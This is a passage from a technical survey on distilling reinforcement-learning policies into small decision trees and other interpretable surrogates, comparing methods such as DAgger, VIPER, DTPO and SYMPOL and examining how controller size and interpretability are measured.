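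Other experiments have also used trees to drive cars. According to Saulières, Cichosz and Pawelczak trained trees and random forests by imitation in the racing simulator TORCS in 2014. In *Learning Interpretable, High-Performing Policies for Autonomous Driving* (2022), Paleja, Niu and colleagues trained trees by reinforcement learning, without a network to copy. Their trees matched or outperformed neural networks in driving tasks while using 300 to 600 times fewer parameters. The team also demonstrated the method on 14 small robot cars.

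If its inputs described the car and the road instead of pixels, a decision tree could test whether the centre of the road ten metres ahead is more than a metre to the left of the car. This condition means the same thing on every track, unlike a pixel threshold. Such inputs would also help a kernel machine, because it would treat two states as similar when the car had a similar speed and position on the road, even if the images differed.

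*Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* tries this approach on eight Atari games. The trees receive the coordinates of objects such as the player, the ball and the enemy. They can test one coordinate or the difference between two, such as how far the player has moved since the previous frame. Trees with 64 nodes matched or outperformed their teacher networks in six of the eight games. The researchers used sticky actions throughout, so memorised sequences cannot explain this result.

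Even with object inputs and many nodes, trees that tested only one coordinate at a time scored far below the networks in every game. The important quantity in a game is often the distance between two objects or the direction of movement, and a tree that cannot subtract coordinates has to approximate it with a series of single-coordinate tests.

Named objects also make mistakes easier to see. In Pong, one of the tree's six tests used the enemy's vertical position where the ball's would have made more sense. The two are 99.9% correlated in normal play, so the mistake did not affect the score, but it mattered in a modified game where the enemy stands still after returning the ball. The researchers replaced the enemy's position with the ball's in the tree's program, and the tree then played well in both versions without retraining. The same mistake would have been harder to notice in a tree of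 pixel thresholds, where it would have been a test on the brightness of some point near the edge of the screen.

The object list can leave out something important. If it omits the oxygen gauge in the diving game Seaquest, no tree can learn to surface for air, and if it treats the walls in MsPacman as background, the tree cannot find its way through the maze. Long lists are also a problem, because letting tests use differences between coordinates multiplies the number of possible tests. The researchers therefore removed inputs that never change, which reduced Seaquest's inputs from 172 to 54.

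The coordinates in these experiments came directly from the game's memory. A controller with only a camera needs another program to find the objects, and in recent work that program is usually a neural network. People can then read how the tree uses the road's position, but they still have to trust a network to locate the road.

Ha and Schmidhuber's own racing controller has a more extreme version of this problem. Two networks compress the images and predict what comes next, and a controller with only 867 parameters turns their outputs into steering, acceleration and braking. It averaged 906 points on random tracks, enough to solve the task. The controller is a simple weighted sum, but its inputs are numbers the networks learned to produce, and nobody has identified what they stand for.

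## Why can a surrogate that agrees with the network still fail?

A surrogate can match the network in 99% of the states the network visits and still lose most of the reward. One reason is that a mistake can take the surrogate into states that its training data did not cover, where it makes more mistakes. Another is that some mistakes reduce the reward far more than others, but all mistakes lower the percentage of matching actions equally.

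### How small errors add up

Suppose a tree copies a network that balances a pole for 200 steps, and in each state the network visits, the tree has a 0.1% chance of choosing the wrong push. If the tree recovered from every mistake, it would make an average of 0.2 mistakes per episode and the return would hardly change. If instead the first mistake tips the pole into positions that were never in the training data, and the tree earns nothing afterwards, it loses about 19 of the 200 steps on average. In a 400-step episode it loses about 71, almost four times as many, because it has twice as many chances to make the mistake and about twice as many steps left to lose.

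Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give the general limit. If the student errs with probability ε in the teacher's states and each step costs at most 1, then

student's total cost ≤ teacher's total cost + T²ε

where T, the horizon, is the number of steps. In the example T²ε is 40, so the loss of 19 steps is well within it. Some tasks do make the extra cost grow with the square of the horizon, so nobody can improve the formula without further assumptions. It describes the worst case, though, and many tasks are kinder.

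Ross and colleagues demonstrated the problem on a racing game whose track floats in space, so a badly steered kart falls off. A simple linear controller learned to steer from images recorded while a person drove. Recording more laps did not reduce the number of falls, because the laps were all very similar and contained no examples of getting back to the middle of the track. In *Super Mario Bros.*, the teacher was a planning program that always jumped well before an obstacle. The student often got stuck against one, because the recordings contained no examples of getting out. The data for the racing surrogates of Dahlin and colleagues also lacked examples of returning to the middle of the track, but the tests may never have exposed this gap.

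A later analysis is more favourable to plain cloning. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, study students trained with the logarithmic loss, which penalises a student heavily for giving a low probability to the teacher's action. They prove that when the teacher always acts the same way in the same state and the student uses one rule for all time steps, the loss of reward grows only in proportion to the horizon. For a fixed amount of data, it is at most roughly

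H × log(number of candidate policies) ÷ n

where H is the horizon and n the number of recorded episodes. The argument counts whole episodes instead of single steps. If a student reproduces all n recorded episodes, it should depart from the teacher at any point in only a small share of new ones, and it can lose no more than the full reward in each of those. With 1,500 episodes and a logarithm of 15, that share is around 1%. In experiments on a simulated walker and an Atari game, with rewards scaled to the same total, the student's shortfall did not grow with the length of the episode.

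The proof assumes that the student can represent the teacher's policy, which a small tree can almost never do. A mountain-car tree with a policy accuracy of 80% probably disagrees with its network many times in every run, however many runs it is trained on. Foster and colleagues say that their results extend to students that cannot represent the teacher, but they leave a thorough study of that case to others. The older concern about compounding errors therefore still applies to small surrogates, even if it was overstated for large networks.

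### Collecting the states the student reaches

The remedy that Ross and colleagues proposed is called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. It needs a simulator and a teacher that can label any state on request, and a DQN meets the second requirement easily. The procedure is as follows:

1. Let the teacher control the system, record the states, and train a first student on the teacher's actions.
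2. Let the student control the system and record the states it reaches.
3. Label each of these states with the action the teacher would have chosen there.
4. Add the labelled states to all the earlier data and train a new student on everything.
5. Repeat from step 2, then keep the student that does best in validation.

In an optional variant, the teacher takes some actions during step 2, less often each round. This keeps a poor early student from filling the data with useless states, such as hundreds of frames of Mario standing against the same wall.

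In the kart game, the student trained with DAgger stopped falling off the track after 15 rounds of one lap each. In the Mario game, students trained with DAgger travelled about 3,000 of a possible 4,200 to 4,300 units per stage. The cloned student scored much lower, and its score stopped improving as more of the teacher's play was added.

The guarantee also changes when ε is the error rate in the student's own states. The student then loses at most u × T × ε more reward than the teacher, where u is the most reward that one wrong action can lose if the teacher takes over immediately afterwards. On the mountain car, u is small in most of the state space, because a wrong push usually wastes a step or two. On cart-pole, u can be nearly as large as T, because one wrong push at the wrong moment drops the pole, and the bound is then no better than before.

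DAgger's aggregated data cover more situations than the teacher's own runs, but a small tree still has to fit them with the same number of leaves.

### Weighting states by what a mistake costs

Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, wanted trees small enough for a computer to prove properties such as safety. They found that DAgger produced trees much larger than necessary, because it treats every disagreement as equally bad. Their method, VIPER, uses the teacher's Q-values to give each state a weight:

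weight(s) = V(s) − min Q(s, a)

V(s) is the value of the state under the teacher, which for a DQN is the highest Q-value, and the minimum runs over all the actions. The weight is the loss from taking the worst possible action once and then following the teacher. Here are two invented cart-pole states with 100 steps to go:

| State | Q-value, push left | Q-value, push right | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
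| Pole tipping to the right, near the limit | 4 | 100 | 96 |
| Pole upright and almost still | 99.5 | 100 | 0.5 |

The upper state is critical, because the wrong push forfeits nearly all the remaining reward. The lower one is almost harmless.

VIPER collects and labels data as DAgger does. Before growing each tree, it samples a new table from the aggregated data with replacement, drawing rows with probability proportional to their weight. If the data contain 1,000 rows like the harmless one and 10 like the critical one, the total weights are 500 and 960. Critical rows then make up 66% of the new table on average, compared with 1% of the original data. CART grows an ordinary hard tree from this table, and its early cuts will tend to separate the critical states correctly. After the last round, VIPER keeps the tree that did best in validation. Dahlin and colleagues also balanced their tables,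 but they did not account for how serious a mistake would be.

Bastani and colleagues prove that, for learners with a convex loss, weighting removes the separate factor u from DAgger's bound. A convex loss has no local dips where training can get stuck, and the proof relies on this to ensure that the sequence of students improves. The loss of a decision tree is not convex, so the guarantee doesn't cover VIPER with CART, which is a heuristic modelled on the method in the proof.

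### When better agreement earns nothing

Bastani and colleagues showed how misleading agreement can be by constructing a task in which the more faithful of two students earns no reward. Their construction works for a task of any length, and the numbers here are for one instance.

A corridor has rooms numbered from −9 to 9, and the episode starts in room 0. A prize of 30 lies below room −8, so the agent must move left eight times and then down to get it. Room 9 holds a prize of 29.5. Room −9 is a dead end, and trying to move down from any room except −8 ends the episode. The teacher heads for the larger prize from every room between −8 and 8. The student can only move left in every room or move right in every room.

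The student that always moves left agrees with the teacher in nine of its ten decisions. Its only mistake is in room −8, where it moves past the prize into the dead end, so its return is 0. The student that always moves right agrees with the teacher only in its last decision, in room 9, but its return is 29.5. With 99 rooms on each side of the corridor, the left-moving student would still earn nothing despite 99% agreement, while the right-moving student would earn almost the full return with 1% agreement.

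The order reverses if we measure the value each chosen action gives up. Moving left in room −8 gives up 30. Moving right gives up 0.5 in room 8. It gives up nothing in rooms 0 to 7, because the teacher could still turn back and collect the larger prize.

VIPER's weights would still favour the student that always moves left, which earns nothing, over the one that always moves right. The weight depends on the worst action available, and in every room from −8 to 8 the worst action forfeits the whole 30. The student that always moves left makes one mistake with a weight of 30, while the student that always moves right makes nine, for a total of 270. This cannot happen in the same way on cart-pole, where there are only two actions and the worst one is the only possible mistake. With three or more actions, the weight can be large even when the student's substitution is harmless. It also relies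 on the Q-value of an action that a trained network seldom takes, which may be one of the network's less reliable estimates.

Li, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *Neural-to-Tree Policy Distillation with Policy Improvement Criterion*, avoid the problem by measuring how much value each action in each state gives up compared with the teacher's policy, then choosing the tree's splits to reduce the total loss. In the corridor this would favour moving right. On its own, however, the method did badly with small trees. With at most three nodes, it kept the cart-pole up for 17.8 steps, compared with 175.7 for plain cloning. The losses come from states the teacher visited, and a small tree soon reaches others. Adding a penalty for disagreeing with the teacher raised the result to 175.7 steps, and also resampling the data with VIPER's weights raised it to 189.7.

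### How much smaller the trees became

In 2018 the savings looked dramatic. For the Atari game Pong, Bastani and colleagues distilled a DQN that played from the screen into trees that received seven numbers, including the position and velocity of the ball. The scale runs from −21 to 21, and they recorded the smallest tree that reached each score:

| Pong score | Nodes with VIPER | Nodes with DAgger |
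|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31 | 127 |
| 20 | 127 | 3,459 |
| 21 (perfect) | 769 | 7,967 |

The VIPER tree had to be six times larger to gain the last point of score. On cart-pole, a tree with three nodes (one test and two leaves) balanced the pole for all 200 steps. The teacher there was a network that outputs action probabilities rather than a DQN, and VIPER used the logarithms of those probabilities in place of Q-values. The cart-pole result reveals little about VIPER's special features, since plain cloning was enough for Dahlin and colleagues' smallest hard tree.

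Later experiments let us judge VIPER's two ingredients separately, and the evidence is stronger for collecting new states. Li and colleagues ran VIPER on Pong with trees limited to a size of 80. VIPER's tree scored −7.6 when only the teacher collected the data. Standard VIPER and their own cost-based method both scored at or near the perfect 21.

The evidence for the weights is weaker. Li and colleagues also compared weighted resampling with plain cloning on cart-pole, mountain car and acrobot, a task in which a two-part arm has to swing its tip up to a given height. They used six tree sizes for each task and collected no new states. Weighting gave a lower average return than cloning in 13 of the 18 comparisons, a higher one in three and the same in two. In *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* (2024), Marton, Grams and colleagues compared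 VIPER with a simpler method that they describe as a version of DAgger. On the 500-step cart-pole, VIPER averaged 457 with trees of depth 5 and 480 with trees of depth 8, while the simpler method averaged 446 and 476. The tenfold saving on Pong may depend on the game having a few decisive moments, when the ball is about to pass the paddle, among many frames in which the paddle's movement hardly matters. Some trees may also be too small to benefit from better-chosen data.

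### A poor fit that saves most of the money

The difference between copying a controller and matching its results also appears outside games. In *Value-oriented policy distillation for interpretable wind farm power control*, Bruninx, Verstraeten and colleagues (2026) distilled a controller for a Belgian offshore wind farm. The farm sells its expected output in advance and pays or receives money for any deviation, depending on whether the deviation helps to balance the grid. The controller can set the output above or below the schedule every minute, and payments are settled every 15 minutes. The teacher was a soft actor-critic rather than a DQN. One neural network chooses a finely graded action and another estimates its value.

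With graded actions there is no policy accuracy to report. Bruninx and colleagues measured fidelity with R², which is 1 for a perfect copy and 0 for a student that always outputs the teacher's average action. They trained on 18 months of data from 2022 and 2023 and tested on the following six. The costs are in euros per megawatt of capacity per settlement period:

| Controller | R² | Mean cost |
|---|---|---|
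| No control | – | 3.22 |
| Price threshold, common in industry | – | 1.47 |
| Tree of depth 2 | 0.38 | 1.21 |
| Tree of depth 3 | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| Additive model, chosen with experts | 0.57 | 0.63 |
| The same, weighted by value | 0.57 | 0.58 |
| Full additive model | 0.61 | 0.36 |
| Teacher | 1 | 0.21 |

The depth-3 tree reproduces less than half of the variation in the teacher's actions but achieves 82% of the teacher's saving. Many of the teacher's finer adjustments evidently add little to that saving. Mistakes also have limited effects in this task. An episode lasts only 15 steps and the controller has no influence on the wind, so one poor decision cannot take the student very far from familiar states.

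The additive models are sums of curves, each depending on one or two inputs. To emphasise valuable decisions, Bruninx and colleagues weighted each training example by how much more the teacher earned than the price-threshold controller. This lowered the mean cost from 0.63 to 0.58 without changing R². The 8% reduction is in the expected direction, but it is small and comes from a single test period. Switching from the expert-chosen model to the full one, which has more terms to read, saved five times as much. Unlike VIPER's weights, these are large where the teacher made a lot of money, which is not always where a wrong action would lose a lot.

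Soft trees did worse in this study when they had to be readable. At depth 3, averaging all the leaves gave an R² of 0.56, but using only the most probable leaf, as Frosst and Hinton did, reduced it to 0.27.

### Should small trees learn without a teacher?

If a small tree cannot copy the network, it may be better to search directly for the tree with the highest return. Vos and Verwer (2023) tested this in *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes*. Their method describes the whole task and all trees of a given size as one large system of equations and inequalities, then finds the tree with the highest return. They compared it with VIPER on 13 small tasks, using trees of depth 3 and giving VIPER a teacher that played perfectly. A score of 0 matches random play, and a score of 1 matches the best possible policy of any size.

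Given two hours, the direct search found a better tree than VIPER on eight tasks, tied on three and did worse on two. The frozen-lake task shows how copying even a perfect teacher can fail when the student is too simple to follow it. A walker has to cross a slippery 12-by-12 grid without falling into holes, and VIPER scored 0.19 against 0.68 for the direct search. The teacher often passes through the right-hand side of the grid, so VIPER used leaves to copy its moves there. The student was too simple to get that far and fell into holes on the left, where it had no leaves left.

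This method requires a complete description of the task, including the probability of every transition, and the search time can grow exponentially. It ran out of time on six of the 13 tasks before it could prove its tree optimal, and on tic-tac-toe it scored 0.43 while VIPER scored 0.80. The results prove that better small trees exist, but not that a program learning by trial and error would find them.

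Two newer methods attempt that. DTPO, from *Optimizing Interpretable Decision Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, starts with a single leaf that chooses actions at random. In each round, it plays 10,000 steps, estimates which actions did better than expected, and raises their probabilities. CART then fits a new tree to the adjusted probabilities, and this tree replaces the old one if it improves the training objective. After 1,500 rounds, DTPO returns the best tree it found, with every leaf reduced to its most probable action. SYMPOL, by Marton and colleagues, adjusts the tree's thresholds and choice of inputs by gradient descent. It uses hard yes-or-no tests when the tree acts and treats them as smooth only when computing gradients. Both methods also train a neural network to estimate values, but the finished tree doesn't need it.

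The DTPO study compared its trees with VIPER's on 17 tasks, with at most 16 leaves each and a DQN as VIPER's teacher. VIPER had the higher average return on ten tasks and DTPO on seven. These five show the range:

| Task | DQN | VIPER tree | DTPO tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole, 500 steps | 306 | 367 | 494 |
| Pendulum | −154 | −207 | −628 |
| Frozen lake, 12 by 12 | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.15 |
| Tic-tac-toe | 0.98 | 0.67 | 0.86 |
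| 3D navigation | 0.00 | 0.00 | 49.30 |

VIPER's trees mostly did well where the DQN did and failed where it failed. On the navigation task, the network never learned to reach the goal, so VIPER had nothing useful to copy. Tic-tac-toe was an exception. The DQN played almost perfectly, but the distilled tree lost much of its skill, which supports training trees directly. The frozen lake result favors VIPER. Direct learning did far worse than VIPER there, even though the trees could have twice as many leaves as in the comparison where direct search for the optimal tree had beaten VIPER. With only three training runs per method, the smaller differences are uncertain. Across tree sizes, the study found that VIPER and direct learning performed about equally well on average.

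SYMPOL's results favour direct training more clearly. Its teachers were networks trained with PPO, a method that adjusts action probabilities directly. A VIPER tree of depth 5 has at most 63 nodes, while SYMPOL's trees averaged 50.5 on the control tasks, so these two columns compare trees of similar size:

| Task | Network | VIPER, depth 5 | SYMPOL | VIPER, depth 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole, 500 steps | 500 | 457 | 500 | 480 |
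| Acrobot | −72 | −77 | −80 | −75 |
| Lunar lander | 241 | −200 | −57 | −169 |
| Grid with a gap in a lava wall | 0.760 | 0.456 | 0.953 | 0.801 |

Marton and colleagues call the drop from network to distilled tree "information loss". They measure it as the gap in return between the model they trained and the model they finally use, in units of the typical spread between runs. The gap averaged 3.4 for simple distilled trees of depth 5 and almost exactly zero for SYMPOL. But SYMPOL trains and uses the same tree, so its gap has to be near zero whether the tree is good or bad. On the lunar lander, the SYMPOL tree finished 298 points below the network, and none of that shortfall is included in the measure. Comparing returns directly is fairer, and by that standard SYMPOL was clearly better than the distilled trees on the lander and the lava grid and about equal on acrobot.

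Someone who needs a small controller and has no network yet should probably try both direct training and distillation. If a good network already exists, distillation has a practical advantage. In the DTPO study, VIPER took up to eight hours, compared with two for DTPO, but most of VIPER's time went into training the DQN. The same network can also be distilled into trees of many sizes. Direct training may not succeed at all, since in earlier experiments by Gevaert and colleagues, fuzzy rules worked only when distilled.

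### Explaining a network that already exists

Training a tree directly does not help explain a network that will stay in control. A SYMPOL tree describes its own decisions exactly, but it is trained without the network and may solve the same task in a different way. Marton and colleagues object that after a lossy distillation, nobody can be sure they are interpreting the right policy. This objection, like Rudin's to explaining black boxes, matters much less if the tree replaces the network, because anything lost in distillation then shows up in the tree's return.

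The methods that make a distilled tree perform better can also make it a worse explanation. DAgger and VIPER add training states that the tree reaches by mistake. These states are correctly labelled with the actions the network would take, but the network may never enter them when it is in control. Li and colleagues point out that they can still change the tree's structure. They measured how far the states visited by each Pong tree differed from those visited by the network, where 0 means no difference. The difference was 0.34 for standard VIPER and 0.09 for their own method. VIPER without the added states was about as close to the network as their method, yet its tree scored −7.6 at Pong, worse than standard VIPER's.

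Weighting has a similar effect. It removes most of the training rows in which the choice of action hardly matters, so the tree gets little training in reproducing what the network does there. This saves nodes, which is useful to an engineer who wants to replace the network. But an engineer investigating why the network keeps twitching the cart when the pole is upright would have almost none of the relevant rows left in the training table.

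## How large are the surrogates when everything is counted?

Dahlin and colleagues measure size by counting trainable parameters. This works when comparing a network with a tree, but it leaves out most of a kernel machine, because the stored frames are copied data rather than trained parameters. It is fairer to count every number that a controller needs to choose an action.

### Networks and soft trees

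Each unit in an ordinary network layer has one weight per input and one bias. The mountain-car network has 2 inputs, hidden layers of 24 and 48 units, and 3 outputs:

| Layer | Calculation | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| First hidden layer | 24 × (2 + 1) | 72 |
| Second hidden layer | 48 × (24 + 1) | 1,200 |
| Output | 3 × (48 + 1) | 147 |
| Total | | 1,419 |

This agrees with the published total. A soft tree of depth d has 2^d − 1 inner nodes and 2^d leaves. With n inputs and k actions, each inner node has n weights and a bias, and each leaf has k numbers:

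parameters = (2^d − 1)(n + 1) + 2^d × k

For the mountain car at depth 5, this formula gives 31 × 3 + 32 × 3 = 189 parameters. Dahlin and colleagues report 190, about 13% of the network's total. For cart-pole at depth 3, the formula gives 51 and they report 52. The extra parameter in each case may be the sharpness factor β, if all the nodes share one learned value. Each extra level roughly doubles the total. A mountain-car tree has 765 parameters at depth 7, and at depth 8 it has 1,533, more than the network.

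The cart-pole network is much larger, with 38,531 parameters for a task with four inputs and two actions. Dahlin and colleagues mention four layers but not their widths. One layout that gives exactly this total has two shared layers of 64 units, then two branches with 256 units each. One branch scores the two actions and the other estimates the value of the state:

320 + 4,160 + (16,640 + 514) + (16,640 + 257) = 38,531

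A network of this type, called a dueling network, adds the state's value to every action's score, which cannot change which score is highest. If the network does have this layout, an engineer could delete the value branch, which holds 44% of the parameters, without changing any decision. The soft tree with 52 parameters is 741 times smaller than the network, but some of that ratio exists because the network is far larger than the task needs.

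### A count that cannot be right

For hard trees, Dahlin and colleagues say they count two numbers per inner node, the input it tests and the threshold. They report 330 parameters for the mountain-car tree of depth 7, 446 for depth 8 and 570 for depth 9. But a tree of depth 7 has at most 127 inner nodes, and so at most 254 parameters by this definition.

The figures 330, 446 and 570 may be double the total number of nodes, leaves included. This is a guess, but the mistake would be easy to make because scikit-learn's *node_count* attribute already includes the leaves. A tree whose inner nodes all have two branches has one more leaf than inner nodes, so its total is always odd. Halving the three figures gives 165, 223 and 285, which are all odd.

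The guess does not explain the cart-pole figure. The smallest successful hard tree for that task has 6 parameters, which is correct for the three tests in a full tree of depth 2. Counting two parameters for each of the tree's seven nodes would give 14, so if the guess is right, the researchers counted the two tasks differently.

If the guess is right for the mountain car, the sizes are as follows:

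| Depth | Reported | Inner nodes | Two numbers per inner node | With each leaf's action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 330 | 82 | 164 | 247 |
| 8 | 446 | 111 | 222 | 334 |
| 9 | 570 | 142 | 284 | 427 |

The correction affects the size comparison between soft and hard trees. On the published figures, the best soft tree, with 190 parameters, is much smaller than any hard tree that matched the network. By the stated definition, the hard tree of depth 7 would have only 164 parameters, making it smaller than the soft tree. Counting the action in each leaf raises its total to 247, so the soft tree is again smaller. This size difference is a poor reason to choose either tree, because it depends on how the leaves are counted.

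### Stored frames in the racing controllers

The racing network has more parameters, nearly all of them in one layer:

| Layer | Calculation | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| First convolution | 8 × (7 × 7 + 1) | 400 |
| Second convolution | 16 × (8 × 3 × 3 + 1) | 1,168 |
| First ordinary layer | 128 × (1,024 + 1) | 131,200 |
| Output | 12 × (128 + 1) | 1,548 |
| Total | | 134,316 |

Dahlin and colleagues point out that their best kernel machines are also the simplest, measured by the number of support vectors. Across the three tracks, the simplest machine kept 28% of its 3,661 training frames as support vectors, or about 1,025. Each frame has 9,216 pixels, so even this machine stores about 9.4 million numbers, 70 times as many as the network. The machine that kept 99% of its frames stores about 33 million, roughly 250 times the network's total.

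The trained weights add very little to this. According to scikit-learn's *Support Vector Machines*, each support vector has one fewer weight than there are classes, so with 12 actions each frame has 11 weights. With the 66 constants, one for each pair of actions, the smallest machine has about 11,300 trained numbers. The machine also needs its frames to choose an action, so counting only the trained numbers, which come to a twelfth of the network's size, understates how large it is.

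The gap is narrower when measured in bytes. A grey pixel takes one byte and a network weight usually takes four, so the kernel machine would need about 18 times as much memory as the network. For each decision, it also has to compare the new frame with all 1,025 stored frames, pixel by pixel, which takes about 9.4 million subtractions and as many multiplications.

The hard trees are smaller than the racing network. A tree of depth 20 could have a million leaves, but one grown from 3,661 frames has at most 3,661 leaves. Its tests need at most 7,320 numbers. Adding the leaves' actions brings the total to about 11,000, less than a tenth of the network's. A soft tree would have saved little space even if it had learned to drive. Each inner node needs 9,217 numbers, so a soft tree of depth 4 has 138,447 parameters, slightly more than the network.

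### Networks left out of the count

Some recent surrogates look small because part of the controller is still a neural network. In *ReShap*, a convolutional network turns the Atari screen image into 16 numbers, and the tree tests those numbers. The network is based on a design called NatureCNN. With that design's standard layers, it would have about 128,000 parameters, all of which the controller needs to play.

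*ReShap* also prints smaller trees than the ones it evaluates. It cuts the printed trees to depth three for legibility, which leaves at most seven tests, but the returns and fidelity scores it reports are for the full trees.

Emunds, Blüml and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Meta-Policies for Neural Decision Making*, are more explicit about what they leave out. Their system, NEXUS, has a short list of rules that chooses between skills, and each skill is a neural network that picks the actual moves. In the diving game Seaquest the skills are fighting enemies, rescuing divers and surfacing. One rule, for example, chooses surfacing when oxygen is low or the submarine has collected all the divers. Emunds and colleagues compare two versions with NUDGE, an earlier system whose rules choose the moves directly:

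| Controller | Rules | Conditions in total | Average checks per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| NUDGE | 16 | 46 | 23.56 |
| NEXUS, one rule applies at a time | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| NEXUS, several rules may apply | 2 | 3 | 2.50 |

Emunds and colleagues state that the figures for NEXUS cover only the rules. A reader can tell from the rules why the submarine is heading for the surface, but not why it moved left on the way. In the two-rule version, another network makes the final choice when several skills are allowed, so even the choice of skill is only partly readable. This version has the lowest numbers in the table, but less of it is readable than of the four-rule version.

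### The whole model and a single decision

The total also doesn't show how much of the model a single decision uses. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, discusses this as simulatability. In the strictest sense, a model is transparent if a person can take in all of it at once, which means they should be able to start from the inputs and parameters and work through every calculation behind a prediction in a reasonable time. Lipton notes that a decision tree can have many nodes while each prediction follows only one path, and suggests two versions of simulatability, one based on the model's total size and the other on the computation needed for a single prediction.

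The mountain-car controllers differ greatly in how much of the model each decision uses. The network uses all its weights for every decision, which takes 1,344 multiplications. The soft tree of depth 5 has 31 inner nodes with two multiplications each, and a reader generally has to work through most of them to be sure of finding the most probable leaf. The hard tree of depth 7 has 82 tests, but a decision takes at most seven comparisons.

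As trees grow, the difficulty of checking the whole controller increases faster than that of checking one decision. The trees in *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, which copy networks that each control one member of a team, have about 1,800 inner nodes at depth 15 and 4,200 at depth 20. A patient person can check one decision, which takes at most 15 or 20 tests, but checking that the controller never does something dangerous means considering all of the tests, which requires a computer at that size.

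Lipton concludes that no type of model is interpretable by nature, and that a deep tree may be less transparent than a compact neural network. What counts as a reasonable time to work through a model is subjective, but Lipton argues that, given human limits, people can disagree by only a few orders of magnitude. By that standard, a tree with three tests is clearly readable as a whole, and a kernel machine with 9.4 million stored numbers clearly isn't. The mountain-car trees, with dozens of tests, are somewhere in between.

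Extra numbers in a tree can sometimes make the controller easier to understand. In *Temporally Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees*, Hirota, Sane and Paleja (2026) train trees that output a short sequence of planned actions at each step, rather than only the next one, so that a person can see the plan. This makes the trees larger, so the researchers add and remove branches during training, which reduces tree size by up to 50%. Their best trees, which started from a distilled policy, matched neural networks in three of four domains with up to 80% fewer parameters.

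### Forty thousand policies written out in Python

Lipton's two versions need different measurements, and Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) proposed one for each in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*. They use the policy's size in bytes as a proxy for the effort of reading the whole policy, and computing time per decision as a proxy for the effort of working out one action. The proxies are meant to be used so that researchers don't have to run a study with people.

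They distilled networks into 15 kinds of student: linear policies, trees with single-input tests and trees with slanted cuts in five sizes each (4 to 128 nodes), and small neural networks in four sizes (two layers of 2 units to two layers of 16). They repeated the distillation with different methods and amounts of data, producing about 40,000 policies. About 35,000 were for simple control tasks, 5,000 for simulated robots and only 400 for four Atari games, where the students received lists of objects instead of pixels.

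Measuring these policies as they came out of the software would have been misleading. Libraries run some models with fast array operations and others step by step, and each adds its own overhead. Kohler and colleagues therefore "unfolded" every policy into plain Python with each operation written out. Their example is a linear policy for the mountain car, where p is position and v is velocity:

push left: 0.969p − 30.830v + 0.575

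do nothing: −0.205p + 22.592v − 0.63

push right: −0.763p + 8.237v + 0.054

The car takes the action with the highest score. At position −0.5 and velocity 0.02, the scores are −0.53, −0.08 and 0.60, so it pushes right. At the same position but velocity −0.02, the scores are 0.71, −0.98 and 0.27, so it pushes left. The whole policy consists of nine numbers, compared with 1,419 in Dahlin and colleagues' network.

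Before unfolding, policies of the same type had nearly the same measured size and speed regardless of how many parameters they had, which contradicts studies in which people rated models of different sizes differently. After unfolding, the measurements depended on the number of parameters, as they should.

The ranking of model types then changed with the proxy. Trees were simpler than neural networks when measured by time per decision, but a network could be simpler than a tree with a similar number of parameters when measured in bytes. This is the distinction Lipton drew, though some of the difference may come from the measurements. Each level of a tree written in Python is indented by four more spaces, so a test eight levels down starts with 32 spaces. If the bytes are those of the program text, this indentation makes deep trees seem more complex without making them harder to read. The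 time measurement probably makes networks seem too simple, because a processor multiplies two decimals about as quickly as it compares them, whereas a person needs far longer to multiply.

Kohler and colleagues also found that behavioural cloning produced worse students on the control tasks and the robots than DAgger, which adds states that the student reaches to the training data. The teachers in the comparison they plotted were not DQNs. With DQN teachers on Atari, DAgger worked better with VIPER's weights than without them. The students nearly always matched their teachers on simple control tasks, but typically fell well short on the robots and the Atari games.

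To compare size with performance, Kohler and colleagues ran the best policy of each type for 100 new episodes on each task. No type was best on every task. A small neural network gave the best trade-off by both proxies on the lunar lander, while a tree did on Pong, where models above a certain complexity failed to solve the game. The researchers suggest that simplicity can help prevent overfitting, meaning that a simpler student is less able to learn accidental details of its training data.

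None of the students solved Seaquest, where the state has 180 numbers, compared with 20 in Pong. When Kohler and colleagues trained a statistical model to predict the size and speed of good policies from features of the task, the number of state inputs was the most useful feature, with 81% of the total importance for speed and 36% for size in bytes. The failure on Seaquest is limited evidence, because only some of the 400 Atari policies were for that game and no tree had more than 128 nodes. NEXUS does well on Seaquest with four rules, but it uses neural networks for steering.

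Kohler and colleagues also checked the proxies against a third measure, the time a computer needs to prove that a policy never takes certain actions in certain states. They ran 500 random queries for each of four robot tasks, and proofs took less time for policies that were simpler by the proxies. They tested only linear policies and neural networks, because trees need different proof software and the times would not be comparable. The result supports using the proxies to compare networks of different sizes, but not to compare a network with a tree.

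### Cutting a finished tree

A distilled tree is often larger than it needs to be, because CART keeps splitting for as long as the user allows. Ringer and Tokic (2026), building on work by Kohler and colleagues, allowed up to 1,024 leaves and then pruned the trees. Even on cart-pole, the tree grew far beyond the few leaves it needed.

Only one of their ten tasks, the mountain car, had a DQN as the teacher. The unpruned tree for that task came within a point of the network's return and never grew beyond 340 leaves, even when the limit was 2,048. A tree with 340 leaves has 339 tests and needs 1,018 numbers, including the leaves' actions. Gevaert and colleagues matched a DQN on the same task with two fuzzy rules, which use about ten numbers.

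Ringer and Tokic tried three ways of pruning. The first cuts every branch at a maximum depth. The second turns a node into a leaf if nearly all its training examples have the same action. The third runs the tree, counts how often the controller visits each node, and removes a batch of the least visited ones. It then runs the smaller tree and keeps the change if the return is still acceptable. Otherwise, it splits the batch in half and tries each half separately. After every cut, pairs of neighbouring leaves with the same action merge into one, which makes the tree smaller without changing any decision.

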